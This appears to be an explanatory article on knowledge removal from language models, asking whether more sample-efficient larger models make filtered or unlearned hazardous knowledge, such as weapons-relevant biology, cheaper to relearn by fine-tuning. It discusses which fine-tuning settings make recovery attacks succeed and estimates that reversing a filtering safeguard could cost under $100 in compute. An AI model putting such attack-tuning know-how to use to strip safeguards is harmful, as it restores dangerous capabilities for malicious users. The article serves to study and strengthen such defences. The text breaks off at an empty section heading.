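# Do more sample-efficient models shrink the safety margin from removed knowledge?

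## Removed knowledge, relearning cost and the argument that scale erodes protection

Knowledge removal is the attempt to build an AI model that is generally competent but lacks knowledge of one subject, usually one that could help someone do serious harm. The standard example is the biology of dangerous pathogens. Anyone with a copy of the model can train it on the missing material, so researchers tend to rate a removal method by how much retraining it takes to undo. They have mostly measured this on small models. Larger models generally need fewer examples to learn something new, so these measurements may overstate how well the same method would protect a larger one.

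### How a language model learns

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers (often billions of them) that set the strength of the connections inside the network, and they store everything the model has learned.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen text, for example to make a general model better at legal drafting. Because it changes the weights just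 as pretraining does, it can teach a model a subject that its developer left out.

Loss, the score that training reduces, is the average of −ln *p* over a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model scores 0.69 nats on a token it gave a probability of one half, and 2.30 nats on a token it gave one tenth. A model that knows little medicine predicts medical articles badly, so its loss on them is high. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore use loss on medical text as a stand-in for medical ability, partly because their smaller models were too weak for exam questions to be informative. It is a rough stand-in, since predicting a journal article is very different from treating a patient.

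### Filtering and unlearning

The forget domain is the subject a developer wants the model not to know, and the retain domain is everything the model should still know. The hardest knowledge to retain is usually the material closest to the forget domain. Rathi and Radford use medicine as their forget domain and try to preserve biology. They chose medicine because models small enough for repeated experiments have no dangerous abilities to measure. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) work with models that predict sequences of amino acids instead of sentences. Their forget domain is viral proteins.

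Pretraining data filtering removes material on the forget domain before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for biology that could be relevant to weapons. A keyword list screens every document, and more than nine in ten pass with no further check. A small text classifier scores the rest and drops those above a threshold. Rathi and Radford filter single tokens, so an article on farming can lose a clause about vaccines and keep everything else. O'Brien and colleagues put the computation for their classifier at under 1% of that used for training. But the developer then has to pretrain a model on the remaining data, so filtering doesn't help if the model already exists.

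Post-training unlearning starts from the finished model and changes its weights so that it no longer shows the knowledge. One simple method minimises

−L(forget) + α · L(retain)

where L is the loss on each kind of text. This drives the loss up on the forget domain and holds it down on the retain domain, and the constant α sets the balance between the two. Another method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), disturbs the network's internal activity on forget-domain text and preserves it on other text.

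An unlearned model that gives wrong answers may still contain the correct ones. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) distinguish removing information from making it harder to reach. They count a fact as removed only if the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the correct answer is zero. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If the true year had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way. If some trace of the fact remains, retraining may only have to uncover it, which is likely to be much quicker than learning the fact from scratch.

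To measure how much knowledge a filter removed, researchers train an unfiltered baseline, a model of the same size trained the same way on the full data. The filtering gap is the difference in forget-domain performance between the filtered model and this baseline before either is fine-tuned.

### Why protection comes down to cost

A company that runs its model on its own servers has other defences. It can block suspicious questions, scan answers and close accounts. These defences don't work for an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Users can switch off any filter outside the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the job laborious. *Distance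 Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of unlearning, found that the knowledge eventually returns with every method it tested, "so the question is how fast".

The relearning cost is the fine-tuning data, compute or money needed to bring a model with removed knowledge up to a stated target. When it is used to measure safety, it is called the relearning margin, meaning what an adversary must spend to undo the removal. Safe makers similarly rate a safe by how many minutes it resists a drill. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats malicious fine-tuning as part of any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model. Closed models are also at risk, because someone could steal the weights and fine-tune them as freely as if they had been downloaded.

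Deeb and Roger point out that relearning time can show whether unlearning removed anything only if the unlearned model is compared with a model never trained on the subject, and pretraining such a model is expensive. A filtered model is the natural candidate, if the filter is good. They also note that some methods slow down fine-tuning directly, so a model could appear to have lost knowledge it still has. Casper and colleagues say it is not clear that developers can build in enough resistance to create a meaningful barrier. The argument about scale concerns how the margin changes over time, so it would matter even if today's margins were comfortable.

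### The erosion argument

The case for expecting the margin to shrink is short:

1. Larger models learn new material from fewer examples.
2. The relearning margin is the amount of material that a model with removed knowledge needs in order to relearn the subject.
3. So the relearning margin shrinks as models grow.

The first premise is about sample efficiency, which is how few training examples a model needs to reach a given level of performance. The second is close to a definition, but it measures relearning by the amount of training material. Measuring it in money could give a different result, since each token costs more to process on a larger model. People who work on filtering have taken the conclusion seriously. Maiwald and colleagues started their project with the hypothesis that larger models might recover removed knowledge from fewer tokens.

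A related but separate worry is that no filter is perfect, so some forget-domain text always slips through. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that a large enough model could pick up a dangerous ability during pretraining from a handful of such leaks, and Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether larger and more sample-efficient models need more extensive filtering. Both worries involve sample efficiency, but at different stages. Leaks let the model learn more during pretraining than the developer intended, while the erosion argument applies even to a flawless filter, because the adversary supplies the missing text afterwards.

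The conclusion does not follow from the first two premises without a third, that a larger model has no more to relearn than a smaller one. Similarly, someone who reads twice as fast will finish a book in half the time only if it is the same book. People rarely state this third premise, perhaps because it sounds harmless, since the forget domain is the same set of documents whatever the size of the model.

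But researchers usually count a filtered model as recovered when it matches an unfiltered baseline of the same size, and a larger baseline learns more from the forget-domain documents in its training data. The filtered model never sees those documents, so it can improve on the subject only through what carries over from related text. If the baseline improves faster with size than the filtered model does, the filtering gap widens, and the larger filtered model has more to relearn before it has recovered. Maiwald and colleagues raise this point against their own starting hypothesis, arguing that the calculation must include both the initial gap and the speed at which the model closes it.

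In the simplest version, with a gap *G* in nats and a steady speed *v* in nats per token, the tokens needed for recovery are

T = G / v

Suppose a small model starts 0.2 nats behind its baseline and closes 0.01 nats per million tokens, so it needs 20 million tokens to catch up. A larger model that learns twice as fast would need only 10 million to close the same gap, and the erosion argument would be right. But if the larger model started 0.4 nats behind, it would also need 20 million tokens, and at 0.6 nats it would need 30 million. The margin, measured in tokens, grows when the gap grows by a larger factor than the learning speed.

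Real fine-tuning is not steady, though. It tends to go quickly at first and then slow down, and this makes life harder for the reply. Suppose that each token closes a fixed share of the remaining distance, and count the model as recovered once it is within a small tolerance ε of its baseline. If *r* is the rate at which the distance shrinks, the tokens needed become

T = ln(G / ε) / r

In this case, the number of tokens needed for relearning grows only with the logarithm of the gap. Suppose a small model starts 0.4 nats behind, and a model counts as recovered when its gap falls to 0.04. A larger model that closes its gap at twice the rate would have to start 4 nats behind, ten times as far, to need the same number of tokens. A gap that widens with model size therefore doesn't necessarily preserve the safety margin. The outcome depends on how much the gap widens and on the shape of the learning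 curve. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general theoretical point that relearning time depends on the model's starting loss and on how training changes that loss, and that the amount of information removed determines neither.

The gap need not widen in every setting. It would narrow if larger models learned more from data that leaked through the filter, or if they got better at working out the forget domain from neighbouring domains. The reply also relies on comparing the filtered model with an unfiltered twin that itself improves with scale. An adversary who wants a fixed level of ability does not care how good that twin would have been, and a larger filtered model may start closer to that level than a smaller one did. With unlearning, the gap can be misleading from the start, because a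 model that merely hides its knowledge may look far behind its twin but have very little to relearn.

### Size, training compute and capability

People often state the erosion argument in terms of "more capable" models. That phrase can refer to the number of parameters, the amount of training computation or what the model can do, and these do not always increase together.

Size is the parameter count. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training took, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common approximation, which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses among many others, is

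C ≈ 6 · N · D

for a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens. Two models of the same size can therefore differ a great deal in compute. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, lists a model with 3 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens at 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, with the same number of parameters and 9 trillion tokens, at nine times as much. It works the other way round as well. In the same list, a model with 1 billion parameters took slightly more compute than one with 8 billion, because its developer trained it on nine times the text.

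Experiments on scale differ in whether they increase training data along with model size. Rathi and Radford use compute-optimal training, in which the number of tokens grows with the number of parameters, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. With D = 20N in the formula, compute grows with the square of size, so a model with ten times the parameters takes a hundred times the compute. The unfiltered baseline at the larger size is also trained on ten times as much forget-domain text, which could widen the gap regardless of the effect of size alone. Maiwald and colleagues train every model on the same number of tokens, so ten times the parameters means ten times the compute and no extra text.

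Capability is an even looser term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to cover the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them under specific conditions. It also finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone. A developer can make a model much better at mathematics without making it larger, by training it to reason at length before it answers. It is an open question whether that model would also relearn a missing subject from fewer examples, and a trend measured across parameter counts doesn't answer it.

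## How a relearning margin is measured, and why the unit decides the trend

Relearning can be measured in tokens or in computation, and the two units can give opposite trends with model size for the same experiment. The trend also depends on the target the model has to reach and on the test used to decide whether it has reached it. The standard example of such an experiment is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological weapons.

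### The steps of an experiment

Researchers first need a forget domain and a way to test knowledge of it. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 four-option questions about biology that is close to weapons research but harmless in itself. Random guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so the team made two stricter versions. One leaves out 405 questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model doesn't see the options, and the researchers check which of the four answers it rates as most probable.

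The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, one on the full data and others on filtered data. The unfiltered baseline scored 43.0% on the first version of the test and 36.3% on the second. The model with the strictest filter scored 35.4% and 24.4%, the latter no better than guessing. An adversary therefore has 8 to 12 percentage points to recover, and even the baseline got more than half the questions wrong on both versions. To check whether filtering had simply made models worse at multiple-choice tests, the team trained one filtered model and the baseline on general multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points, so the gap did not change.

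The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on 24,453 scientific papers from the makers of the test. These included the papers behind the test's questions, so the imagined adversary had nearly ideal training data. Each run went through the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens.

A relearning margin is meant to measure how much training a competent adversary would need, so researchers also have to look for the settings that work best against their own model. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. *Distance Is Not Enough* found that a rate set too low recovers nothing and a rate set too high wrecks the model. The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns an error into a change of weights, mattered even more. Three of the study's five optimizer settings did not work as attacks, so a team that tried only those three would have concluded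 that its models were very safe.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, took more care over this than most. They mainly study actively suppressing a subject during pretraining, but they also trained models of four sizes with document filtering alone, using medicine as the forget domain. For each model, they searched for the learning rate that reached the target in the fewest steps and confirmed that the next rates up and down were slower or failed. The best rate for their largest filtered model was half the best rate for the smaller ones, so using one rate for every size could have caused part of any trend in the results.

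*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* gives a more extreme example. The researchers rescaled some of the weights in a 14-million-parameter model without changing its outputs. They then trained each version, with the same settings, to memorise 128 arbitrary associations. Reaching the same loss took between 865 and 1,825 steps, depending on the version. All the versions started with the same knowledge, so with fixed settings the relearning time partly depends on how the weights are scaled. An adversary who tunes the attack to each version could presumably remove some of that difference.

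The last step is to record when the model reaches its target, which depends on how often researchers test it. Glarou and Jaggi tested after every training step, or every 40,960 tokens. Maiwald and colleagues, in their work on protein models, mostly tested every 500 steps, or about 131 million tokens. They report the amount of training needed as a range between two tests. If a model had already recovered by the first test, they know only that it needed less training than that.

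Some studies instead fix the amount of fine-tuning and measure how much accuracy returns. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gives every unlearned model the same short fine-tuning on 50 documents. This is a reasonable way to rank methods, which is all the paper claims to do, but it doesn't measure how much fine-tuning a model needs to recover its lost accuracy. A model that regains half its lost accuracy in 500 steps might regain the rest in another 500 or in another 50,000.

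### What 305 million tokens bought

*Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models resist up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues call a model tamper-resistant if its score stays below the baseline after fine-tuning. In a post about the project, they write that all the models improved with fine-tuning but that the filtered ones were "still noticeably worse" than the baseline. The experiment ended before the filtered models had recovered, so the step and token counts measure the length of the attack, not the amount of fine-tuning needed for recovery. By contrast, a model protected only by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the network's internal activity on forget-domain text, returned to the baseline's level after a small amount of fine-tuning.

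So 305 million tokens is an underestimate of what this attack would need to fully recover the removed knowledge, though it could still be an overestimate for a better attack. O'Brien and colleagues say they made their attacks as strong as they could, but accept that other attacks might recover more.

More than a year later, Maiwald and colleagues estimated the cost of the experiment. The original team had reported about 17 hours on two H200s, which are high-end AI chips. Maiwald and colleagues take this to cover all four of the team's fine-tuning runs, and they estimate that one full run takes close to 10 chip-hours. That comes to $50 at $5 per chip-hour, and they conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100.

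The arithmetic behind the $50 figure holds up. By the usual formula, one run takes 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million operations, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁹. An H200 running at a third of its peak speed would need a little over ten hours. But "reversing" overstates the result. Maiwald and colleagues describe the 305 million tokens as enough to recover the lost performance, but in the original experiment the attack only narrowed the gap.

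For safety purposes, the difference may not matter much. If full recovery took ten times as many tokens, the compute would still cost only about $500, compared with roughly $60,000 for pretraining the model (15,632 chip-hours at $4 an hour). O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that anyone able to run the first hundred can run a few thousand more at little extra cost.

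WMDP's developers reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and tests, and O'Brien and colleagues infer that collecting good fine-tuning material could take an adversary tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. Dangerous material would probably be harder to collect than a harmless stand-in. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, the data costs hundreds of times as much as the computation, and the $50 figure leaves out nearly all of the total cost. Maiwald and colleagues state that their estimate assumes the adversary already has a suitable dataset.

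### The units

Suppose a filtered model with *N* parameters needs *D* tokens of fine-tuning to reach its target, and its developer pretrained it on *P* tokens. The simplest unit is *D* itself, which is a natural choice if text on the subject is scarce. However, *D* counts the same text again on each pass. In *Deep Ignorance*, the 305 million tokens were about 150 million tokens of text, used twice.

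The share of pretraining tokens is

share = D / P

It compares the adversary's effort with the developer's. For *Deep Ignorance* it was 0.06%, or about one token for every 1,800 in pretraining.

The number of floating-point operations, *C*, is again about 6 · *N* · *D*, with *D* now counting only the fine-tuning tokens. Researchers count operations differently. Maiwald and colleagues add a term for the part of the network that relates tokens to each other. O'Brien and colleagues found that their own pretraining took 8.32 · *N* · *D* operations rather than 6 · *N* · *D*, mainly because they saved memory by repeating some calculations. The counting method alone can therefore change the figure for the same experiment by nearly 40%.

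Money follows from computation:

cost = C / (peak speed × utilisation) × price per hour

Maiwald and colleagues assume an H100 chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, 34% utilisation and a price of $4 an hour, so 10¹⁸ operations cost about $3.30. This cost will fall as chips get cheaper, even if the models don't change. It also covers only one successful run. An adversary who doesn't know the best settings also has to pay for failed attempts, which published costs usually leave out.

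Many papers also count training steps, the least useful unit because a step can contain any number of tokens. A step was about 33,000 tokens in *Deep Ignorance* and 262,000 in the protein experiments.

### One result in several units

Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models show how much the unit matters. The team pretrained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, then fine-tuned it on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research. They recorded how many tokens of fine-tuning it took for the model's loss on other PubMed articles to fall to that of an unfiltered model of the same size. The first two columns below come from their results, and the other two follow from the formulas.

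| Parameters | Fine-tuning tokens | Per million pretraining tokens | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 58 | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 27 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 12 | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 5 | 6.2 × 10¹⁴ |

From the smallest model to the largest, the tokens needed for relearning fall by about a quarter, their share of pretraining falls about twelvefold, and the computation rises about sevenfold. Someone could therefore cite the share to argue that scale destroys the protection, or the computation to argue the opposite.

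Most of this comes from multiplying and dividing by model size. The largest model has about nine times as many parameters as the smallest, so it needs about nine times the computation for each token, and the team pretrained it on nine times as many tokens. If the two models had relearned equally efficiently, needing the same number of fine-tuning tokens, the share would still have fallen ninefold and the computation would still have risen ninefold.

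Suppose the tokens needed for recovery change with model size as *N*ᵃ. Under compute-optimal training, the share then changes as *N*ᵃ⁻¹ and the computation as *N*ᵃ⁺¹, so the share falls and the computation rises for any *a* between −1 and 1. In these experiments, *a* is about −0.1. Retraining a ninefold larger model would take less computation only if the model needed less than a ninth of the tokens, and the share would hold steady only if it needed nine times as many. Because both trends appear across such a wide range of *a*, a falling share is weak evidence for the erosion argument, and rising computation is weak evidence against it.

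The share also depends on how much text the developer used for pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues gave all their protein models the same number of pretraining tokens, so the share in their results varies only with the number of tokens used in the attack. O'Brien and colleagues used about 80 tokens per parameter, four times the compute-optimal amount. If they had trained the same model on a quarter of the text and the attack had stayed the same, the share would have been four times as high.

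The number of tokens is the only one of these measures that reflects how fast the models relearned, and it barely changes here. Each training step used 40,960 tokens, so the smallest model recovered after about three steps and the largest after about two and a half, a difference of less than one step. Glarou and Jaggi averaged over three fine-tuning runs, but they pretrained each model only once. It is safer to say that the number of tokens needed was roughly flat than that it fell by a quarter.

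All these costs are tiny. On the assumptions above, recovering the largest model takes less than two seconds on one H100 and costs about a fifth of a cent. The costs are low partly because the models are small, but they also raise the question of what exactly the models have recovered.

### Moving and fixed targets

Glarou and Jaggi compare each filtered model with an unfiltered baseline of the same size. Larger baselines are better at medicine, so the target rises with model size. A fixed target is one absolute level of ability for all model sizes, such as a particular loss or an exam pass mark.

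The two can give opposite trends. Imagine a small and a large model, the large one with ten times the parameters, and suppose that it relearns twice as fast:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the unfiltered baseline | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Loss of the filtered model | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Learning speed (nats per million tokens) | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tokens to match its own baseline | 20 million | 25 million |
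| Tokens to reach a fixed loss of 2.8 | 40 million | 5 million |

The larger model needs 25% more tokens to reach the moving target, so the protection seems to have grown slightly. It needs only an eighth as many to reach the fixed target, a loss of 2.8, because it had learned more from everything the filter let through and started most of the way there. But reaching the fixed target still takes a quarter more computation, since each token takes ten times as much on the larger model. The larger model would therefore be much easier to retrain for an adversary short of text, but slightly harder for one short of chips.

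Rathi and Radford's results show the same thing with real models. They express the filtering gap as a compute slowdown, the ratio of the compute used to train a filtered model to the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on the forget domain. To calculate it, they draw a line through the losses of unfiltered models trained with different amounts of compute and find where it reaches the filtered model's loss. For a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on document-filtered data, the slowdown was about 30-fold.

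Under compute-optimal training, a thirtieth of the compute corresponds to between a fifth and a sixth of the parameters. Before any fine-tuning, the filtered model was therefore about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. The relearning margin is zero for an adversary who needs only that level, but one who wants to match an unfiltered model with 1.8 billion parameters still has the whole gap to close.

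A fixed target is closer to what matters for safety, but nobody knows where to set it. Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmark yet links their scores to actual biological risk. The models that researchers have the budget to train may also be too weak to reach any worrying level, however long they are fine-tuned. Researchers can set a moving target at every model size without judging what is dangerous, which is probably why experiments on scale tend to use one. But a moving target measures how long it takes to undo the filter's effect, and that time can keep getting longer while the time needed to reach a dangerous level gets shorter.

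### Matching the loss and answering the questions

A model can also recover on loss long before it recovers on a test. When the PubMed loss of their filtered models matched the baseline's, Glarou and Jaggi measured the models' loss on the text of the correct answers to four sets of medical questions, and found no recovery. The smallest filtered model's loss on these answers was 1.36 higher than the baseline's before fine-tuning and 1.39 higher when its PubMed loss matched. At 521 million parameters, the gap grew from 1.37 to 1.54.

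This is less strange given how little the models had read. The 0.12 million tokens amount to about 60 excerpts of 2,048 tokens each. The four question sets have over 20,000 questions in total, and 60 excerpts from research articles cannot contain more than a few of the answers. They are enough to teach a model what a research article looks like, such as the order of the sections, the way authors report a dosage or a *p*-value, and the stock phrases and abbreviations.

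Every token in an article counts equally towards the loss, but most carry no medical fact. Suppose one token in twenty carries one, and a filtered model's loss on those tokens is 2 nats higher than the baseline's. This adds 0.1 nats to its average loss. If its loss on the other tokens falls to just over 0.1 nats below the baseline's, the averages match even though the model still hasn't learned the facts. There is a good chance of this, because the filtered model has just been trained on PubMed articles. The baseline, which sets the target, learned its medicine from educational web pages and had no such training.

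In one study, filtered models matched the baseline's loss after 0.10 to 0.13 million tokens. In *Deep Ignorance*, they were still behind the baseline on exam questions after 305 million, over 2,000 times as many. The studies differ in too many ways for that ratio to mean much in itself. It would be a mistake to conclude from the first figure that filtering is worthless, or from the second that it is thousands of times stronger than the first suggests. Exam questions come closer than loss to testing whether a model knows something, although a model can get some of them right by picking the longest answer.

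### Comparing costs from different papers

The three studies of filtering have little in common beyond the general idea:

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi | Maiwald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 113 to 1,030 million | 8 million to 3 billion |
| Forget domain | Biology related to weapons | Medicine | Viral proteins |
| Pretraining tokens | 550 billion | About 20 per parameter | About 315 billion at every size |
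| Main test of recovery | Exam accuracy | Loss on PubMed articles | Loss on protein sequences; predicting the effects of mutations |
| Longest fine-tuning run | 305 million tokens | 16 million tokens | 1.3 billion tokens |

Even the tokens differ, since they are pieces of English words in the first two studies and mostly single amino acids in the third.

Technical choices can matter more than model size. Glarou and Jaggi used the Muon optimizer in their main experiments, but they also trained and attacked some models with AdamW, which is older and more common. Changing the optimizer roughly doubled the number of tokens the smallest filtered model needed, from 0.13 million to 0.27 million, whereas a ninefold change in model size had changed that number by a quarter at most. The study material also has a large effect. *Distance Is Not Enough* found that an attack is strong when the adversary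 has the exact examples the model was made to forget, and that indirect substitutes recover far less.

To show that their attack was unusually long, O'Brien and colleagues listed ten earlier papers that had tried to restore biological knowledge by fine-tuning. The longest attack in each paper ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps, and the number of different training examples ranged from 2 to more than 54,000. These are the amounts each team tried, which could be far more than its attack needed. This means that a safeguard that survived an 8-step attack and one that failed under a 3,000-step attack might be equally strong.

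A trend has to come from models of several sizes that one team trained, filtered, attacked and tested in the same way. *Deep Ignorance* used only one model size. If its result were plotted with those for smaller models, the slope would mostly reflect the differences in the table.

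## Evidence that larger models learn new material from fewer examples

The erosion argument rests on the premise that larger models learn new material from fewer examples. Most studies that vary model size support it, but their estimates of the reduction in data needed by a model with ten times the parameters range from about twofold to more than a hundredfold. Much of that spread comes from combining results for different kinds of learning: training a model from scratch, fine-tuning a finished one, and picking up a single fact from scattered mentions. Relearning a removed subject is a kind of fine-tuning, the kind of learning with the least evidence.

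### Training from scratch

The classic result comes from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. The larger models reached any given loss in fewer training steps and with less text. With the constants the team reports, the loss of a model with *N* parameters and a dataset of *D* tokens is roughly

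L = [(8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.8 + 5.4 × 10¹³ / D]^0.095

The first term in the brackets reflects what the model is too small to learn, and the second what it had too little text to learn. Solving for *D* gives the amount of text that a model of a given size needs to reach a target:

| Target loss | Text needed with 100 million parameters | Text needed with 1 billion parameters | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
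| 3.00 | 1.1 billion tokens | 0.56 billion tokens | 2-fold |
| 2.85 | 12 billion tokens | 1.0 billion tokens | 12-fold |

So the same two models give a twofold or twelvefold saving, depending on the target loss. According to the formula, the smaller model's loss can never fall below about 2.83, however much text it is trained on. As the target approaches that floor, the amount of text the smaller model needs grows without limit. Any single figure for a larger model's advantage in sample efficiency therefore depends on the target, and a target near the smaller model's floor will exaggerate the advantage.

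### What a head start is worth

A model that relearns a subject has already read a great deal of other text. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much that helps. They pretrained models of many sizes on English text and fine-tuned them on Python code, then trained models of the same sizes on Python alone. For each fine-tuned model, they calculated how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch, which they call the effective data transferred. In one example, they fine-tuned a model with 40 million parameters on 300,000 characters of Python, and pretraining helped as much as about a thousand times that amount of additional Python.

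When fine-tuning data was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results well:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

*D_T* is the effective data transferred, *D_F* is the amount of fine-tuning data (both in characters) and *N* is again the number of parameters. For transfer from English to Python, *k* was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

Take a model with 100 million parameters and fine-tune it on 30 million characters of Python. The formula gives

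D_T = 19,000 × (3 × 10⁷)^0.18 × (10⁸)^0.38 ≈ 460 million characters

A model with ten times the parameters gets 10^0.38, or 2.4 times, as much out of the same text. To match the 460 million, it needs only about 230,000 characters of fine-tuning data instead of 30 million, a reduction by a factor of 10^(0.38/0.18), or about 130. Hernandez and colleagues round the ratio of the exponents to two and say that a tenfold increase in model size is equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in fine-tuning data.

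This number is easy to misread. With the same fine-tuning text, making the model ten times larger increases the effective data transferred by a factor of 2.4, which is a fairly modest gain. The reduction in fine-tuning text is so large because additional text helps so little here. With α at 0.18, ten times as much Python raises the effective data transferred by a factor of only 1.5, so nearly all of the larger model's fine-tuning text can be removed before it loses its advantage.

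The team also tried pretraining on an even mix of English and code in languages other than Python. The exponent β stayed at 0.38, but α fell to 0.096, so the same calculation gives a reduction in data of about 9,000-fold. That figure is unreliable, because a small error in such a small exponent changes it enormously. The direction of the change is still relevant to filtered models, because they too have usually been trained on a lot of text about subjects close to the one they lack.

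If the tokens needed for recovery scale with model size as *N*ᵃ, as in the earlier discussion of units, the 130-fold saving corresponds to an *a* of about −2.1. At that exponent, a larger model would need less computation as well as less text. The models that Glarou and Jaggi filtered and retrained gave an *a* of about −0.1. Their moving target explains part of the difference, but the Python exponents don't predict that experiment's result.

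Hernandez and colleagues caution that they tested only Python, used training settings suited to ordinary text, and, on their smallest datasets, ended training before the learning rate had finished its initial rise. Their formula also covers only the low-data regime, which they define as at most a tenth of the data needed to bring a model close to its best possible loss. Beyond that range, pretraining could hurt. Small models pretrained on English ended up worse at Python than models with no pretraining, an effect the researchers call ossification.

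### Size is only one influence on fine-tuning

The models in that study differed in little but size, whereas published models usually differ in many ways at once. In *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 30 published models with between 100 million and 7 billion parameters on translation, summarisation and instruction-following, using between 200 and 1.6 million examples. Choosing the largest model was a poor way to find the one that would do best after fine-tuning, and choosing the one with the best score beforehand was no more reliable.

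They describe the loss of any one model after fine-tuning on *D* examples as

L = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

where *E* is the best loss the model could reach with unlimited data and *B* and β depend on the model and the task. The interesting term is *D_l*, the "pre-learned data size", which stands for how much of the task the model had in effect learned already. While *D_l* is large compared with the new data, extra examples make little difference to the loss. In these terms, filtering is an attempt to push *D_l* for one subject towards zero. How far it gets depends on what else the model has read, and two models of the same size can have read very different things.

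The subject affects how much data a model needs at least as much as the model's size does. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 30 tasks from fields such as law, medicine and finance, using between 50 and 5,000 examples for each. The model needed only a few dozen examples to match or exceed human performance on some tasks, and thousands on others. Its accuracy before fine-tuning did not predict how many examples a task would need. With model size fixed, changing the task changed the amount of data needed by a factor of roughly 100. A trend with model size that researchers find for medicine may therefore not hold for virology, let alone for a subject outside biology.

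### Rare facts

Loss on Python code is weak evidence of how a model learns particular facts. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) studied this directly in *From Data to Knowledge*. They trained eight models on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia, using four network architectures at two sizes each. They tested the models on facts that link two things, such as a country and its capital. They estimated how often each fact appeared in the training data by counting the Wikipedia sentences that mention both things.

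They also fitted a curve for the chance that a model recalls a fact it has met *x* times:

p = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

A higher α means that the model learns more from each mention. Solving for *p* = ½ gives the number of mentions at which a model has an even chance of knowing a fact, which is easier to interpret than α. The last column below comes from that calculation, and the other figures are the team's. Rare facts are those with fewer than 1,024 mentions. Each arrow runs from the smaller model to the larger.

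| Architecture | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy on rare facts | Accuracy on frequent facts | Mentions for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 209 → 355 | 26.2% → 28.6% | 83.4% → 87.5% | 840 → 320 |
| Llama | 208 → 360 | 29.1% → 32.7% | 88.7% → 85.4% | 240 → 110 |
| xLSTM | 247 → 406 | 26.4% → 29.0% | 79.4% → 82.2% | 710 → 280 |
| Mamba-2 | 172 → 432 | 26.8% → 30.5% | 82.2% → 81.4% | 660 → 210 |

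On rare facts, the larger model scores two to four percentage points higher in every comparison. On frequent facts there is no consistent pattern, and the larger Llama model does worse than the smaller one. Presumably any of these models can learn a fact that appears in thousands of sentences. Larger size seems to help with material that a model sees only occasionally.

The curve is so flat that a few points of accuracy correspond to a large difference in exposure. The larger Llama model has 1.7 times the parameters of the smaller one and needs fewer than half as many mentions. Architecture matters about as much as size. The smaller Llama model needs fewer mentions than the larger GPT-2 and xLSTM models, although it has only a little over half their parameters. If developers find better architectures, models could learn faster without getting bigger.

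The counting method is crude, because a sentence can mention Germany and Berlin without saying that Berlin is the capital. The team could do only a limited number of training runs, so small differences could be noise. They also leave open whether the trend continues above a billion parameters.

### Why larger models keep rare material

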